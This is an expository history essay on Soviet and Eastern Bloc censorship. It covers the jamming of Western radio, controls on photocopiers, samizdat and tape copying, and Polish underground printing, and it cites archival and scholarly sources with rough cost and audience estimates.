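The ban was better at stopping people from repeating foreign news than from listening to it. People could hear the BBC under a blanket, but anyone who repeated the news had to trust whoever heard it, and courts punished repeating it more heavily. In Hensle's reading, the police had few resources and aimed at deterrence, so they could tolerate a good deal of evasion. The state also undermined its own ban in places by closing down the Stuttgart transmitter in the evening so that Allied bombers could not steer by it. After 9.15 pm, some Black Forest valleys could receive no German programme but got a clear signal from Switzerland.

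### How jamming worked

After the war Soviet citizens had to register their radios and pay a yearly tax on them. The number of sets that could receive foreign stations still grew noticeably between 1945 and 1952, according to the CIA's *Radios and Radio Listening in the USSR and the Soviet Zone*. Soldiers had brought some home from abroad, and Soviet factories made others. The government turned to jamming foreign broadcasts.

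A jammer is a transmitter that sends noise on the same frequency as an unwanted station. The listener's radio picks up both, and the programme becomes unintelligible if the noise is strong enough where the listener is. Short-wave signals travel in two ways. The ground wave runs along the surface and fades within tens of kilometres. The sky wave travels up to the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, which bends it back to earth hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. Western stations reached Soviet listeners by sky wave.

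*Radio Jamming in the Soviet Union* (Pleikys, 2006) describes a network with two kinds of jammer. Local jammers of 1 to 20 kilowatts covered a city by ground wave, with a range of about 30 kilometres. Long-range jammers of 50 to 500 kilowatts bounced noise off the ionosphere onto regions 500 to 3,000 kilometres away. Local noise was strong and steady, while long-range noise varied with the ionosphere, which changes by the hour.

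Broadcasters used an effect that engineers called twilight immunity to get past jamming. The highest frequency that the ionosphere reflects drops after dark, and night falls first in the east. A jammer far to the east of its target might already be in darkness, so its noise passed out into space, while a Western station on the same frequency still had daylight along its path and came through clearly.

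Jamming crews also relied on operators, most of them women, to find the programmes. The operators sat in monitoring posts a few kilometres from the transmitters, searched the dial and telephoned the frequencies to the crews. Radio Beijing made their work harder by shifting its frequency slightly in the middle of a programme. It sometimes broadcast Russian-language programmes backwards. The jammers left these alone, but monitors in Moscow taped them and reversed them for the KGB.

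Radio reception was hardest to jam in rural areas. *Memorandum to Central Committee from Politburo Members Ligachev and Chebrikov on Jamming* (1986) reports local jamming in 81 cities. Circles with a 30-kilometre radius around all of them add up to some 230,000 square kilometres, about 1 per cent of the Soviet Union. Long-range jamming covered about 30 per cent. Together, local and long-range jamming reached areas where 100 to 130 million of the country's roughly 280 million people lived, though Ligachev and Chebrikov admitted that the quality varied.

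Poland's experience shows how much local transmitters mattered to jamming. The Polish government stopped jamming in November 1956, while long-range stations in the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia kept jamming. Even so, Radio Free Europe, an American-funded station for Eastern Europe, found that Poles could hear its programmes far more clearly and reliably.

### Forty years of noise

The Soviet Union began jamming Voice of America's Russian-language programmes in February 1948 and the BBC's in April. It paused the jamming when East–West relations improved and resumed it when they worsened. It never paused its jamming of Radio Liberty, Radio Free Europe's sister station for the Soviet Union. Radio Liberty reported on the country's own affairs and read smuggled manuscripts on air.

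| Period | Voice of America and BBC | Radio Liberty |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 to June 1963 | on, with short breaks | on from its first day, in March 1953 |
| June 1963 to August 1968 | off | on |
| August 1968 to September 1973 | on, from the invasion of Czechoslovakia | on |
| September 1973 to August 1980 | off | on |
| August 1980 to early 1987 | on, from the Polish strikes | on |
| 1987 to November 1988 | off (BBC from January, Voice of America from May) | on until late November 1988 |

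Some of the pauses in jamming freed transmitters to jam other stations. In 1986 Yegor Ligachev, a senior party secretary, and Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, proposed to stop jamming the BBC and Voice of America and use the equipment against Radio Liberty, Radio Free Europe and two other stations. The Los Angeles Times' *Jamming Elsewhere* reported that when the BBC's signal cleared in January 1987, the transmitters were used to jam Radio Liberty and Deutsche Welle, the West German station.

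By the end of 1988 the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had switched off at least 1,600 transmitters at about 120 sites.

### The cost of jamming

The Los Angeles Times reported a British estimate that jamming cost Moscow $1.2 billion a year, more than all Western governments spent on the broadcasts. In 1988, The Economist's *Radio jamming eases* gave the more cautious estimate that jamming cost at least as much as broadcasting.

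The British estimate looks high. Ligachev and Chebrikov put the network's total power at about 40,000 kilowatts. Even if the stations had drawn twice that from the grid and never switched off, they would have used about 700 million kilowatt-hours a year, worth $35 million at five cents each, or 3 per cent of the estimate. Staff and equipment would have to account for the rest. But Pleikys found that some transmitters ran for 20 years without a major overhaul, and quotes a supervisor in Lithuania who complained in 1975 of missing spare parts and a bad roof.

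The comparison with the broadcasters' costs is more plausible. One Western transmitter could reach many cities, and each city needed its own jammer. If a station added frequencies, the Soviet bloc had to jam those too. But jamming also raised the broadcasters' costs. In 1982 Radio Free Europe's engineers wanted at least four transmitters for each jammed programme on each beam, and proposed replacing their 100-kilowatt transmitters with ones up to five times as powerful.

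Soviet jamming also affected citizens who never listened to foreign stations. Jonas Čepas, who worked for Lithuania's radio frequency service, recalled that the jammers interfered with domestic television and radio, and even with tape recorders and record players.

### Counting the listeners

Until 1970 the stations judged their Soviet audience mainly from letters and anecdotes. Listeners in Romania also wrote to Radio Free Europe. Letters showed that people were listening but were a poor measure of how many, because they came from people with something to say and the nerve to say it, and because postal censors affected how many arrived. Liviu Tofan, who worked for the station's Romanian section, told Radio Romania International that it had an enormous audience. The section is also said to have had higher ratings in its target country than any other section had in its own, though staff were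 not neutral judges of this.

From 1970, researchers working for Radio Liberty interviewed Soviet citizens who were travelling in the West. These travellers were mostly people the state trusted with a passport, and the sample had too many educated city dwellers. The researchers used a computer simulation from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to project the answers onto the whole population. This method can correct for age or schooling, but not easily for differences in loyalty or curiosity between people who could travel and those who could not.

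In the Hoover Institution's *Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR*, R. Eugene Parta, who worked on the surveys, estimates that about 25 per cent of adults listened to Western radio each week in the 1980s. In surveys that Russian institutes ran in the early 1990s, between 30 and 40 per cent of adults, and perhaps more, said that they had listened at some time. These results fit Parta's estimate fairly well, but they are only a loose check because they include people who listened less than weekly, and by then it had become respectable to say yes.

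Radio Liberty's weekly audience rose from 10 per cent of adults in 1988 to 16.8 per cent in the second half of 1989, after jamming ended. If the later figure shows what the audience would have been without jamming, then jamming had kept away 40 per cent of it. The rise was steepest in Moscow and Leningrad, where jamming had been heaviest, which suggests that the end of jamming caused much of it, although 1989 was also an extraordinary year for news. But the total audience for Western radio grew only slightly, because most of Radio Liberty's new listeners came from other Western stations, so jamming had mainly changed which station people heard.

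Jamming also made listening more tedious. In the early 1980s, 51 per cent of listeners said they tuned in less often than before jamming resumed in August 1980. The weekly audience had returned to its 1980 level by 1984, but people were hearing fewer programmes.

The audience had its sharpest recorded fall without any new jamming, dropping from 25.6 per cent of adults in 1985 to 18.9 per cent in 1986 as censorship loosened and Soviet newspapers and television became livelier. Parta suggests that Soviet leaders may have seen similar numbers in secret polls and concluded that they could safely stop jamming. If so, they misjudged the effect, because the audience climbed back towards its earlier size, and by 1989–90 more than 50 million people were listening to Western stations every week.

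## Soviet control of photocopiers, 1950s–1990

Unlike radios, which Soviet citizens kept at home, photocopiers were in offices and institutes. The state owned nearly all of these workplaces, so it could leave most enforcement of copying controls to employers. From the 1960s to the late 1980s, a worker who wanted a photocopy usually needed signed approval, a clerk with a key, and no objection from the workplace's security office.

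### Vladimir Fridkin's machine

Vladimir Fridkin graduated in physics from Moscow State University in 1952, during Stalin's campaign against Jews, but could not find a research post because he was Jewish. A friend of his father gave him a job at a small institute for printing machinery. There he built the first Soviet photocopier, using a high-current generator, sulphur crystals and a photographic enlarger. The journalists Andrei Soldatov and Irina Borogan tell the story in their book *The Red Web*, whose first chapter appears in full in Keren's *Free Chapter of The Red Web*. Fridkin told it himself in 2015 in the IEEE History Center's *Oral-History:Vladimir Fridkin*.

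The machine worked by electrophotography, which most office copiers have used since. A plate coated with a material such as selenium holds an electric charge in the dark and loses it wherever light falls. The operator charges the plate and projects a page onto it. Light from the white paper discharges the plate, but the areas matching the black letters stay charged. Powder sticks to these areas, and the operator transfers it to a clean sheet and fixes it with heat. Photographing a page and developing the film in liquid took much longer.

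Fridkin believed his machine was the first of its kind in the world, but the American inventor Chester Carlson had made a dry copy in 1938. Soldatov and Borogan write that Fridkin got the idea from an article by Carlson in the Lenin Library, while Fridkin said he had known nothing of Carlson and rediscovered the process.

The government liked the invention at first. A minister came to see it and ordered mass production at a factory in Chisinau, in Soviet Moldavia. The state also set up a research institute for electrophotography in Vilnius. When Fridkin moved to the Institute of Crystallography in 1955, he took the original machine with him. The institute displayed new foreign journals every week, and for two years his colleagues came to his room to copy articles they wanted to read at home.

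In 1957 a woman from the institute's security office, who often drank tea with Fridkin, told him she had to take the machine away and destroy it. She knew it was the first in the country, but explained that "people who come over to you can copy some prohibited materials". Fridkin thought of asking the director to protect it, but decided the director was too busy. The machine went to the dump in pieces, except for its selenium plate, which the women of the institute hung in their toilet as a mirror.

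Both accounts probably rest on Fridkin's memory, which was imperfect after almost sixty years. He recalled that Alexander Solzhenitsyn's manuscripts were circulating at the time, but Solzhenitsyn kept his work hidden until the 1960s. The reason Fridkin gave for the order is still plausible. His own research was open and he published all of it, so the security office can only have worried about what visitors might bring to the machine.

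### First departments, Glavlit and the KGB

Nearly every Soviet workplace had a security office like the one that sent for Fridkin's machine. *The materiality of secrets* (Siddiqi, 2023) describes secret government instructions from March 1948 that required each enterprise to have a "secret department". The department answered to the enterprise's director but dealt directly with the security ministry, which later became the KGB. From 1965 it was officially called the "first department". Even bakeries, dairies and sewing factories had one, according to *Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy* (Lezina, 2020). In defence plants the first department came under a deputy director for security, who was usually an undercover KGB officer.

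First departments mainly received, registered, copied, distributed and stored secret documents, and made sure that only people with clearance saw them. The 1948 instructions required secret documents to be typed in a separate room with its own typists. At the end of the day the typists had to hand in spoiled pages and the backing sheets that protected the typewriter roller, because the sheets could carry an impression of the text.

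The rules grew longer over the decades. Lezina counts 47 pages in the 1948 instructions and 222 in those of 1987. The list of what counted as a state secret grew from 12 sections in 1926 to 146 in 1980. From 1959 the list was itself secret, so employees could not check whether they were allowed to copy something, and Siddiqi finds that people often assumed more was secret than the law required.

Three other bodies had a say over copying:

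- The police licensed duplicating machines. Rosgvardia (2019), Russia's National Guard, describes a permit system that the police ran during the Second World War. It covered printing shops and duplicators along with guns, explosives, strong poisons and radioactive isotopes.
- Glavlit, the censorship agency, approved texts before publication and kept its own list of forbidden topics. On 7 September 1970 it issued an order on "selective control" of copying machines in organisations and enterprises, which Siddiqi cites from the Russian state archive. The wording suggests spot checks, since nobody could have read every copy.
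- The KGB checked that workplaces were following the rules.

The KGB's role is best known from Sergo Mikoyan's *Eroding the Soviet “Culture of Secrecy”* (2001). He edited the magazine *Latin America* in Moscow, and his father, Anastas, had been one of Stalin's and Khrushchev's closest colleagues. Mikoyan calls fast photocopiers "a nightmare for the KGB", which could not stop state organisations from importing them and had to control their use instead.

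The CIA published the article in its own journal after a conference it had helped to sponsor, and an intelligence agency has an interest in a story about Western machines undermining Soviet secrecy. But Mikoyan was describing his own workplace, and a 1987 newspaper report closely matches his account of how people got their copies. His dates are less reliable. He writes that the KGB's Fifth Directorate, which dealt with ideology, helped to impose the copying procedures in the early 1960s, but the KGB did not create that directorate until 1967. Lezina describes an earlier Fifth Directorate, which dealt with industrial counter-intelligence and merged into another directorate in 1960.

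### How to get a photocopy

Practice varied between workplaces. Put together, the accounts give roughly this procedure:

1. The employee filled in forms to assure the first department that the document contained nothing secret.
2. A manager signed the request. At the Institute of Latin America this was the director or his deputy, until Mikoyan got permission to sign for himself.
3. The employee took the request to a locked room, where a designated operator made the copies. In many factories and institutes, according to Soldatov and Borogan, the KGB kept an eye on the operator.
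4. Secret documents went to the first department instead, which registered and copied them itself.
5. Before a national holiday, the first department wrapped each copier in a cover and put a seal on it, placed so that any sheet coming out would break it. Staff checked the seal when work resumed.

Siddiqi's account of the sealing comes from the memoirs of N. A. Kornev, an engineer at a Leningrad university. First departments worried about holidays because the buildings were empty and somebody might slip in to copy leaflets. A broken seal would have shown that someone had used the machine, but not who had used it or what they had copied.

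The worry was reasonable because photocopiers were so fast. The Xerox 914, the first popular office copier, took under seven seconds a page, according to Cobb Technologies' *For Your Eyes Only*. At that rate, a person alone with the machine could copy a 300-page novel in about 35 minutes, while a dissident with a typewriter and carbon paper needed days to make about four copies.

Copiers could also leak secrets without the leak appearing on any form. According to TechRadar's *The CIA’s most ridiculous Cold War spy weapon was a Xerox photocopier*, the CIA reportedly hid a camera inside the Xerox copier at the Soviet embassy in Washington in the 1960s, but the agency has never confirmed it.

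### Bribes and after-hours copying

Staff often got round the rules. At Mikoyan's institute, somebody bribed the printing section to copy works by the philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev and lyrics by Vladimir Vysotsky, a popular singer whose songs the state mostly refused to publish. The director was furious when he heard about illegal copying, because he expected to be blamed, and he strictly forbade it. Mikoyan writes that the only result was higher bribes. He thought discipline may have been strict inside the KGB and the Central Committee, but that people could evade the restrictions almost everywhere else.

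The KGB knew that people evaded the controls. It sent officers without passes to printing offices to see whether they could get in and use the machines, and they often could. Their superiors then visited the office and reproached the staff for lack of vigilance. This mild punishment suggests that the KGB was willing to tolerate some evasion.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Xerox, KGB, and other tidbits* describes the same controls from inside the newspaper Moscow News in September 1987. Young clerks ran the paper's six Xerox machines in a back office. Anyone who wanted a copy needed signed permission from the head of the secretariat, who looked through the material first. The reporter got around this several times by smiling sweetly, and staff were known to enter the locked office after hours to make copies for themselves. Moscow News was one of the most outspoken papers of the time, so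 its staff may have taken more liberties than people elsewhere.

The controls may still have served their main purpose. People paid bribes for copies of philosophy and song lyrics, and Mikoyan knew of no case in which his institute's printing section had reproduced anything politically dangerous. Soldatov and Borogan write that dissidents had no access to copiers and typed their texts instead. A clerk who would risk a scolding to copy Vysotsky's lyrics might not risk prison to copy a political leaflet. But anyone who did copy political texts at the institute had good reason not to tell an editor with Mikoyan's connections. The controls probably kept most political copying off the fastest machines, though fear of the KGB would have discouraged much of it even without forms or seals.

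### The cost to research and office work

The controls mainly made scientists' work slower. Soviet libraries let anyone read foreign journals in non-political fields, so a physicist could usually see the article he needed. But without a copier he had to read it in the library, take notes by hand, or photograph the pages and develop the film. Until 1957, Fridkin's colleagues had been able to take a copy home the same day. Researchers in politics and economics had a harder time, because libraries kept much of the foreign literature they needed in closed rooms that required a pass. Mikoyan says the permission system for copying hindered research fellows and many other state employees, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

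An example from the wider secrecy system shows how much time such procedures could take. In 1969 a group of Soviet engineers wrote a report of about 350 pages after visiting a machine-tool exhibition in Paris, and the ordinary typists typed it. It then turned out that a recent order had made all reports on foreign trips secret. The first department told the engineers to copy out the whole report by hand so that typists who handled secret documents could retype it. At six pages an hour, the second typing alone would have taken 58 hours. After the head of the organisation pressed the first department, it settled for an ink stamp on the back of every page.

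Harrison (2013), in *Accounting for Secrets*, compares this kind of paperwork to a turnover tax on government business, because each secret document created more documents to track it. The tracking system was also secret, so it had to keep records of itself. His evidence comes from the files of the Lithuanian KGB, where secrecy was presumably heaviest. The forms for ordinary photocopies added slightly to this burden.

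### Copier controls or the planned economy

Soviet offices were backward partly because of the controls, but the planned economy also had a lot to do with it. The Chisinau factory, for example, stopped making copiers after a few years. Soldatov and Borogan point out that the poor quality of its machines was hardly a reason to stop, and imply that the party's fear of free copying played a part. Fridkin's simpler explanation was that American and British companies had developed much better technology. In the 1960s the state bought Xerox machines for the government, the KGB and the headquarters of the Academy of Sciences.

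The state also kept funding research on copiers. In 1987 an institute of electrography, probably the one in Vilnius, was still designing them for civilian use. It had a few defence contracts, as well as a first department, a bureau of guards and a group that protected telephone calls from radio interception. Siddiqi quotes its security report from that year, which discusses at length how foreign spies might find out what the institute really did. This secrecy must have slowed the work, but the state would have closed the institute if it had simply wanted no copiers.

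When personal computers reached Soviet offices in the 1980s, first departments sealed the printers over holidays, as they did the copiers. They left the computers alone because a computer neither used nor produced paper. Siddiqi sees this as typical of a system that guarded documents as objects and paid less attention to the information in them. It also allowed people to copy a text from disk to disk without printing it.

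The slow spread of computers therefore seems to have been due less to the first departments than to lagging industry and trade restrictions. Soviet factories had fallen far behind, and in December 1985 the government created a national research and production programme for personal computers to close the gap, according to Zakharov's *Развитие отрасли массовой вычислительной техники в СССР в 1980-1990 гг* ("The development of the mass computing industry in the USSR, 1980–1990"). Western governments restricted what their firms could sell to the Soviet Union, and Time's *O.K. to Log On, Comrades* reported that the United States eased its limits on desktop computers only in 1989.

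In 1987 some writers at Moscow News still wrote their articles by hand and gave them to a typist, and the paper had no immediate plans to computerise. At Tass, the state news agency in Moscow, editors in the American department worked at video terminals. Both organisations worked under the same censors and KGB, so the difference must have come from something else, most likely money and priority.

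### How the rules ended

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, allowed newspapers to print much that people had once needed to copy in secret. The controls on copying loosened more slowly, and no single decree seems to have ended them. First departments stopped sealing copiers sometime in the late 1980s, although the secrecy instructions were longest in 1987.

In 1988 a new law let citizens set up cooperatives, which were small private businesses. The USSR Council of Ministers' *Proscribed Areas of Cooperative Activity* (1988), a decree of 29 December, allowed them to make copying equipment only under contract with a state organisation that already did so. It banned them entirely from making weapons and drugs and from publishing works of science, literature and art. The Soviet Union had stopped jamming Radio Liberty a month earlier, so people could hear uncensored news while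 private publishing was still illegal.

By March 1989 two photocopy shops had opened in Moscow, and anyone could use them as long as the material was not "anti-Soviet". Alexander Ogorodnikov, a Russian Orthodox activist who had spent years in prison, took his Christian bulletin to both. Keston News Service's *Photocopy shops shun religion* (1989) reports that both refused to copy it.

Later that year the Interior Ministry, which ran the police, announced that it would no longer control copying equipment, according to Cobb Technologies, an American office-equipment dealer. The details need caution given the source, but the police did have a licensing system to end. The Wilson Center's *Excerpt from Protocol No. 182 of the Meeting of the Politburo* (1989) shows that on 18 November 1989 the Politburo considered a proposal to end restrictions on the press and allow foreign media to circulate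 freely. The last elements of state censorship ended in mid-1990, according to Green Left's *Soviet press finds 'freedom' difficult*, a report from Moscow the following year.

The controls probably ended because they served little purpose once newspapers were printing previously banned authors and foreign radio stations came through clearly. The government also wanted more computers in workplaces, which meant more printers to seal. First departments continued to look after secret papers until the end of the Soviet Union.

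## Samizdat, magnitizdat and tamizdat, 1950s–1980s

Soviet citizens without access to a photocopier had three other ways to get around the censor. Samizdat, from the Russian for "self" and "publish", meant typing out a banned text with carbon paper and passing on the copies. Magnitizdat meant copying songs or speech from one tape recorder to another. Tamizdat ("published over there") meant sending a manuscript abroad. A foreign or émigré press printed it, and travellers smuggled copies back. All three grew after Stalin's death in 1953, and people often combined them.

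### Typing with carbon paper

Ann Komaromi, a literary scholar who built a database of some 300 Soviet samizdat journals, told Kristen Alfaro in an interview that people typed on whatever paper they could get. Onionskin was best because it was easy to hide and thin enough to type several carbon copies at once. Authors and editors sometimes asked or paid a typist, usually a woman, to make exact copies. Many readers also retyped a text because they liked it, and some edited as they went. Several versions of Leon Uris's novel *Exodus* circulated among Soviet Jews, some only a fraction of the original length. Readers of Mikhail Bulgakov's *The Master and Margarita* restored passages that the official censors had cut.

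At first people mostly retyped poems and novels. In December 1968 the underground journal A Chronicle of Current Events reported in *Samizdat, Dec ’68* that the year had brought no major prose work but a regular flow of open letters, speeches and news. The journal called its readers "volunteer publishers". The KGB noticed the same change, and in December 1970 it counted more than 400 political, economic and philosophical texts since 1965, according to *Changes in samizdat* (2016) in the Bukovsky Archive, an online collection of Soviet documents named after the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky.

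### How far retyping could go

The number of copies from one typing depended on the machine and the paper. *The “Chronicle” in Russian*, a short history of the journal, reports that the Chronicle's editors made six, a top copy and five carbons. The Chronicle's English website (2026) quotes a line by the songwriter Alexander Galich that puts the figure at four for the Erika, an East German typewriter.

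Suppose a typist makes five legible copies at a time and types ten pages an hour, so a 200-page book takes 20 hours. Suppose also that two of the first five readers retype it, and then four of the next ten.

| Round | Typings | Copies | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 40 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 7 | 35 | 140 |

A typist making five copies at a time, at ten pages an hour, would need 140 hours to produce 7,000 pages, or four hours for each finished copy. That speed is brisk for an amateur, and at six pages an hour the total would be 233 hours. A photocopier making seven pages a minute would produce the same 7,000 pages in a little under 17 hours. On these assumptions, keeping people away from copiers multiplied the work by about eight, even at the faster typing speed.

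Locking up the copiers also multiplied the number of people who had to take part. One person with a key to the copying room could have run off the 35 copies in two or three nights, while the typed edition needed seven volunteers, any of whom might lose heart or get caught. In the example, each typing leads to two more, so ten rounds would produce more than 5,000 copies. But if the police frighten off three typists in four, each typing leads on average to only half of another one, and the chain dies out after about two typings (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), or ten copies. A government that locks up the copiers can therefore limit samizdat by scaring off many of the typists, without catching them all.

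### A Chronicle of Current Events

The best-known samizdat journal, *A Chronicle of Current Events*, first appeared in Moscow on 30 April 1968. It reported trials, searches and conditions in the labour camps, and the poet Natalya Gorbanevskaya edited the first issues anonymously. Six weeks later Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, identified her to the party leadership, along with Pavel Litvinov and Pyotr Yakir. His memo (Bukovsky Archive, *A Chronicle of Current Events*, 2016) cites "operational information", which probably came from informers or hidden microphones.

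Knowing the names did not let the KGB stop the journal. Police arrested Gorbanevskaya in December 1969 and she spent a year in psychiatric detention, but other editors took over. According to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group, copies passed along a chain in which each person knew only the person before them and the person after them. Readers sent news back to the editors by the same route. An informer in the middle could directly expose only two people, and the KGB then had to work outwards from them.

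The KGB came closest to shutting down the Chronicle in 1972 and 1973. Time's *Soviet Union Crackdown on Dissent* described scores of interrogations in "Case 24", the KGB's investigation to find the Chronicle's editors, correspondents and typists. The KGB arrested Yakir, and a Moscow court tried him and Victor Krasin in August 1973. Because the KGB threatened to arrest any new editor, three issues stayed unpublished until May 1974. The Chronicle then came out regularly again for several years.

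The KGB seized all of issue 59 of the *Chronicle* while searching a flat in February 1981, according to a notice in *The “Chronicle” about itself*. It also stopped the last issue, dated 31 December 1982, from circulating, and in November 1983 it arrested the last editor, Yury Shikhanovich. Of the 65 numbered issues, 63 reached readers.

The Chronicle also became harder to copy as it gathered more news. Surviving typescripts in the Iofe Center's *Selected issues of the Chronicle of Current Events* run to nine sheets for October 1968 and 38 for July 1972. *The Chronicle itself goes on, courageously and mysteriously, against all probability* (Crowfoot, 2025) reports that issue 63, dated December 1981, had 230 pages and did not appear in Moscow until March 1983. A volunteer typing ten pages an hour could have retyped a 1968 issue in an evening but would have needed 23 hours for issue 63.

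### Convictions, warnings and informers

Two articles of the Russian criminal code covered most samizdat cases. Article 70 punished "anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda", and Article 190-1, which the government added in 1966, punished spreading false statements that defamed the Soviet system. In the *Committee for State Security Report on Anti-Soviet Propaganda and Anti-Socialist Elements* (1975, Wilson Center), Andropov told the party leadership that courts had sentenced 1,583 people under the two articles from 1967 to 1975, against 3,448 for anti-Soviet agitation in the nine years before. The earlier total includes 1,416 convictions from 1958 alone.

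Typists as well as authors could go to prison. In January 1968 a court sent four people to labour camps over two samizdat collections: Vera Lashkova, who had helped type them, and three men who had compiled, edited or written for them. The mathematician Vadim Yankov wrote an open letter to Soviet workers about the Polish strikes, and was sentenced to four years in a camp followed by three of exile.

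The KGB relied much more on warnings than on convictions. Its officers called this "prophylactic work", which usually meant a summons and a stern conversation, and sometimes a public reprimand at the person's workplace. A KGB table in the Wilson Center's *About Some Results of Preventive-Prophylactic Work of the State Security Organs* (1975) lists 121,406 people warned this way between 1967 and 1974. Courts later punished 150 of them, or about one in 800. For anti-Soviet agitation, the KGB warned 96 people for every one convicted.

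These figures cover careless talk as well as typing, and Andropov was using them to defend his policy to his superiors. People who never meant to repeat the offence would also look like successes. Still, giving many people a warning that took little effort would make sense against retyping, because each typist frightened into stopping would also prevent the later copies that others would have made from theirs.

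Informers told the KGB whom to warn. According to a memo quoted in Bukovsky's *Judgement in Moscow* (Bukovsky Archive), Andropov knew in June 1968 what Pyotr Grigorenko, a dissident former general, had said to an acquaintance about a planned petition to the United Nations. The KGB must have learned this from the acquaintance or a microphone. In Czechoslovakia the police also tried to identify typists from defects in their typewriters' letters.

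### Songs on X-ray film and tape

People copied forbidden music before home tape recorders existed. From the late 1940s, enthusiasts fitted a recording stylus to a second gramophone and cut songs into used X-ray film, one disc at a time. Hospitals gave the film away because it was a fire risk and they had to destroy it each year. Sellers could hide 25 discs in each coat sleeve, as Siefert describes in *Underground Music Reproduction and Distribution in the US and USSR*. Most of the songs were tangos and other popular tunes. The government banned the discs in 1958 and sent some of the makers to prison.

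A few years later the government made the discs obsolete by selling tape recorders. Soviet factories produced almost half a million a year by 1965 and more than a million by 1970, and X-Ray Audio's *Under the Lens* puts total sales over the following decades at fifty million. Tens of thousands of X-ray records had circulated, compared with millions of magnitizdat tapes.

In Sargent's *Refrains of Dissent*, the Leningrad collector Vladimir Kovner recalls an early session with the songwriter Bulat Okudzhava in 1961. Twenty friends sat in a room of a communal flat with a couple of tape recorders. Friends then brought blank tape and copied the recording for free. If an hour of songs takes an hour to copy and everyone has access to two machines, the number of tapes can double every hour.

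Sound quality fell with each copy, much as carbon copies grew fainter, and differences in tape speed could make a baritone sound like a contralto, but listeners put up with it. Vladimir Vysotsky gave hundreds of unauthorised concerts in smaller towns, and people brought their own recorders. An online database now lists 245 live recordings of one of his songs.

### Why the state sold tape recorders

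The Soviet government probably had several reasons for selling millions of tape recorders while sealing its photocopiers. A tape recorder was a household product, and the leadership had promised people a better life. Workplaces could guard their copiers, but similar control over recorders in private flats would have required a register of millions of homes. The secrecy system also concentrated on paper rather than recordings.

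Content also affected how the state treated magnitizdat. Most bard songs, as Russians called poems sung to a guitar, avoided open politics, and party leaders' children played them at home. Time's *Soviet Union: Music of Dissent* reported that the state had not declared magnitizdat illegal and that there were no known arrests. Macalester College cites research by Martin Daughtry showing that police searching homes often took typescripts and left tapes alone. But when the KGB searched Kovner's flat in 1965, it took his tapes as well. He got them back but lost his teaching job.

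By the early 1970s nobody could have recalled the tapes, and the authorities preferred to put pressure on the singers. The Writers' Union expelled Galich, whose songs attacked Stalin by name, in December 1971, and he had to emigrate in 1974. The Communist Party expelled Okudzhava in 1972.

Allowing recorders also weakened the control of text. A KGB study of students in 1976, which Bukovsky quotes, found that many had taped banned works from foreign radio or typed them out. Controls on copiers could not prevent this, because the students were copying from broadcasts.

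### Sending manuscripts abroad

A text had to leave the country before a foreign station could read it on air. Samizdat reached the West in diplomatic mail and journalists' press pouches, and with tourists and visiting scholars, according to Komaromi. One such typescript was an essay on peace and intellectual freedom by Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb. A New York Times correspondent in Moscow turned it down as a likely forgery. The historian Andrei Amalrik then gave a copy to Karel van het Reve, a reporter for the Dutch newspaper Het Parool, which published the essay in July 1968. The New York Times followed two weeks later.

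*The Year 1968 in the History of Samizdat*, written for the Cold War Radio Museum by Mario Corti, who worked for Radio Liberty from 1979, lists presses in Frankfurt, Paris, Amsterdam, New York and Ann Arbor, Michigan, that printed Soviet writing in Russian. A printed edition of a few thousand was far cheaper per copy than a typed one, but it exposed the author to prosecution. In February 1966 a Moscow court convicted Andrei Sinyavsky and Yuli Daniel, who had secretly published abroad. The authorities wanted a public verdict and invited a selected audience, but protests spread, and readers copied the defendants' final speeches onto thousands of sheets of cigarette paper.

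Smuggling books back was slow and risky, and each copy reached only the people it was passed to, whereas radio could reach many listeners at once without smuggling.

### Reading samizdat on the air

In 1968 Radio Liberty set up a unit in Munich, later run by Peter Dornan, to collect samizdat for broadcasting. The unit had selected 3,000 texts by the end of 1971 and had issued more than 6,500 when it closed in 1992. These documents were only part of the samizdat in circulation and excluded most literature, which émigré publishers already printed. Dornan's staff checked names and events against Soviet newspapers because some Western experts believed Moscow's claim that samizdat was fabricated.

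From autumn 1968, announcers read whole documents aloud. Historians disagree about how the texts reached Munich. Friederike Kind-Kovács describes a smuggling system with agents on both sides of the border. Corti rejects this and says most arrived as photocopies from émigrés, scholars and groups such as Amnesty International. He was defending his former employer, but he had also handled the documents himself.

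By a rough calculation, one broadcast reading could reach as many people as 20,000 typed copies of a book. Radio Liberty's weekly audience in 1988, while it was still jammed, was 10 per cent of adults, or perhaps 20 million people. If one in a hundred of them heard a particular reading, it had 200,000 listeners. At ten readers per copy, typists would have needed 4,000 typings and 80,000 hours to reach as many people with the 200-page book. Most listeners needed no new equipment, since Soviet citizens owned 36 million short-wave sets, according to a 1974 Radio Liberty estimate reported in Culture del dissenso's *Soviet Songwriting*.

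Radio also reached people outside the circles where typescripts circulated. Mikhail Delone, a young Moscow teacher who emigrated in 1975, said he listened to Western stations because samizdat never seemed to get to him. A state research institute found that 32 per cent of Moscow students, and 59 per cent of 16-to-18-year-olds, listened to foreign radio at least once or twice a week. Nobody knows what share of them tuned in for samizdat rather than music or news.

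### Printing presses in Poland

Polish dissidents began by retyping too. In 1976 the Workers' Defence Committee, which helped workers punished for strikes, debated whether to continue. Some members liked retyping because it made every reader a participant, and feared that mass production would provoke the police to crush the group. Younger members wanted machines and won. According to Bertram's *A Community in print*, dissidents from Lublin smuggled in the first duplicator from the West that spring. A duplicator pushes ink through a stencil, so typing a page once can yield hundreds of copies. Activists in Warsaw later bought four more duplicators at an American embassy sale.

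The Polish government controlled the supply of paper and printing materials and required publishers to have licences. Activists quietly bought paper in state shops, made ink with washing detergent, and moved their printing machines between cellars. In 1977 the underground publisher NOWA secretly had 3,000 copies of a banned novel printed at a state printing house. Producing 3,000 copies of a 200-page book on typewriters, five copies at a time, would have taken 600 typings and 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work.

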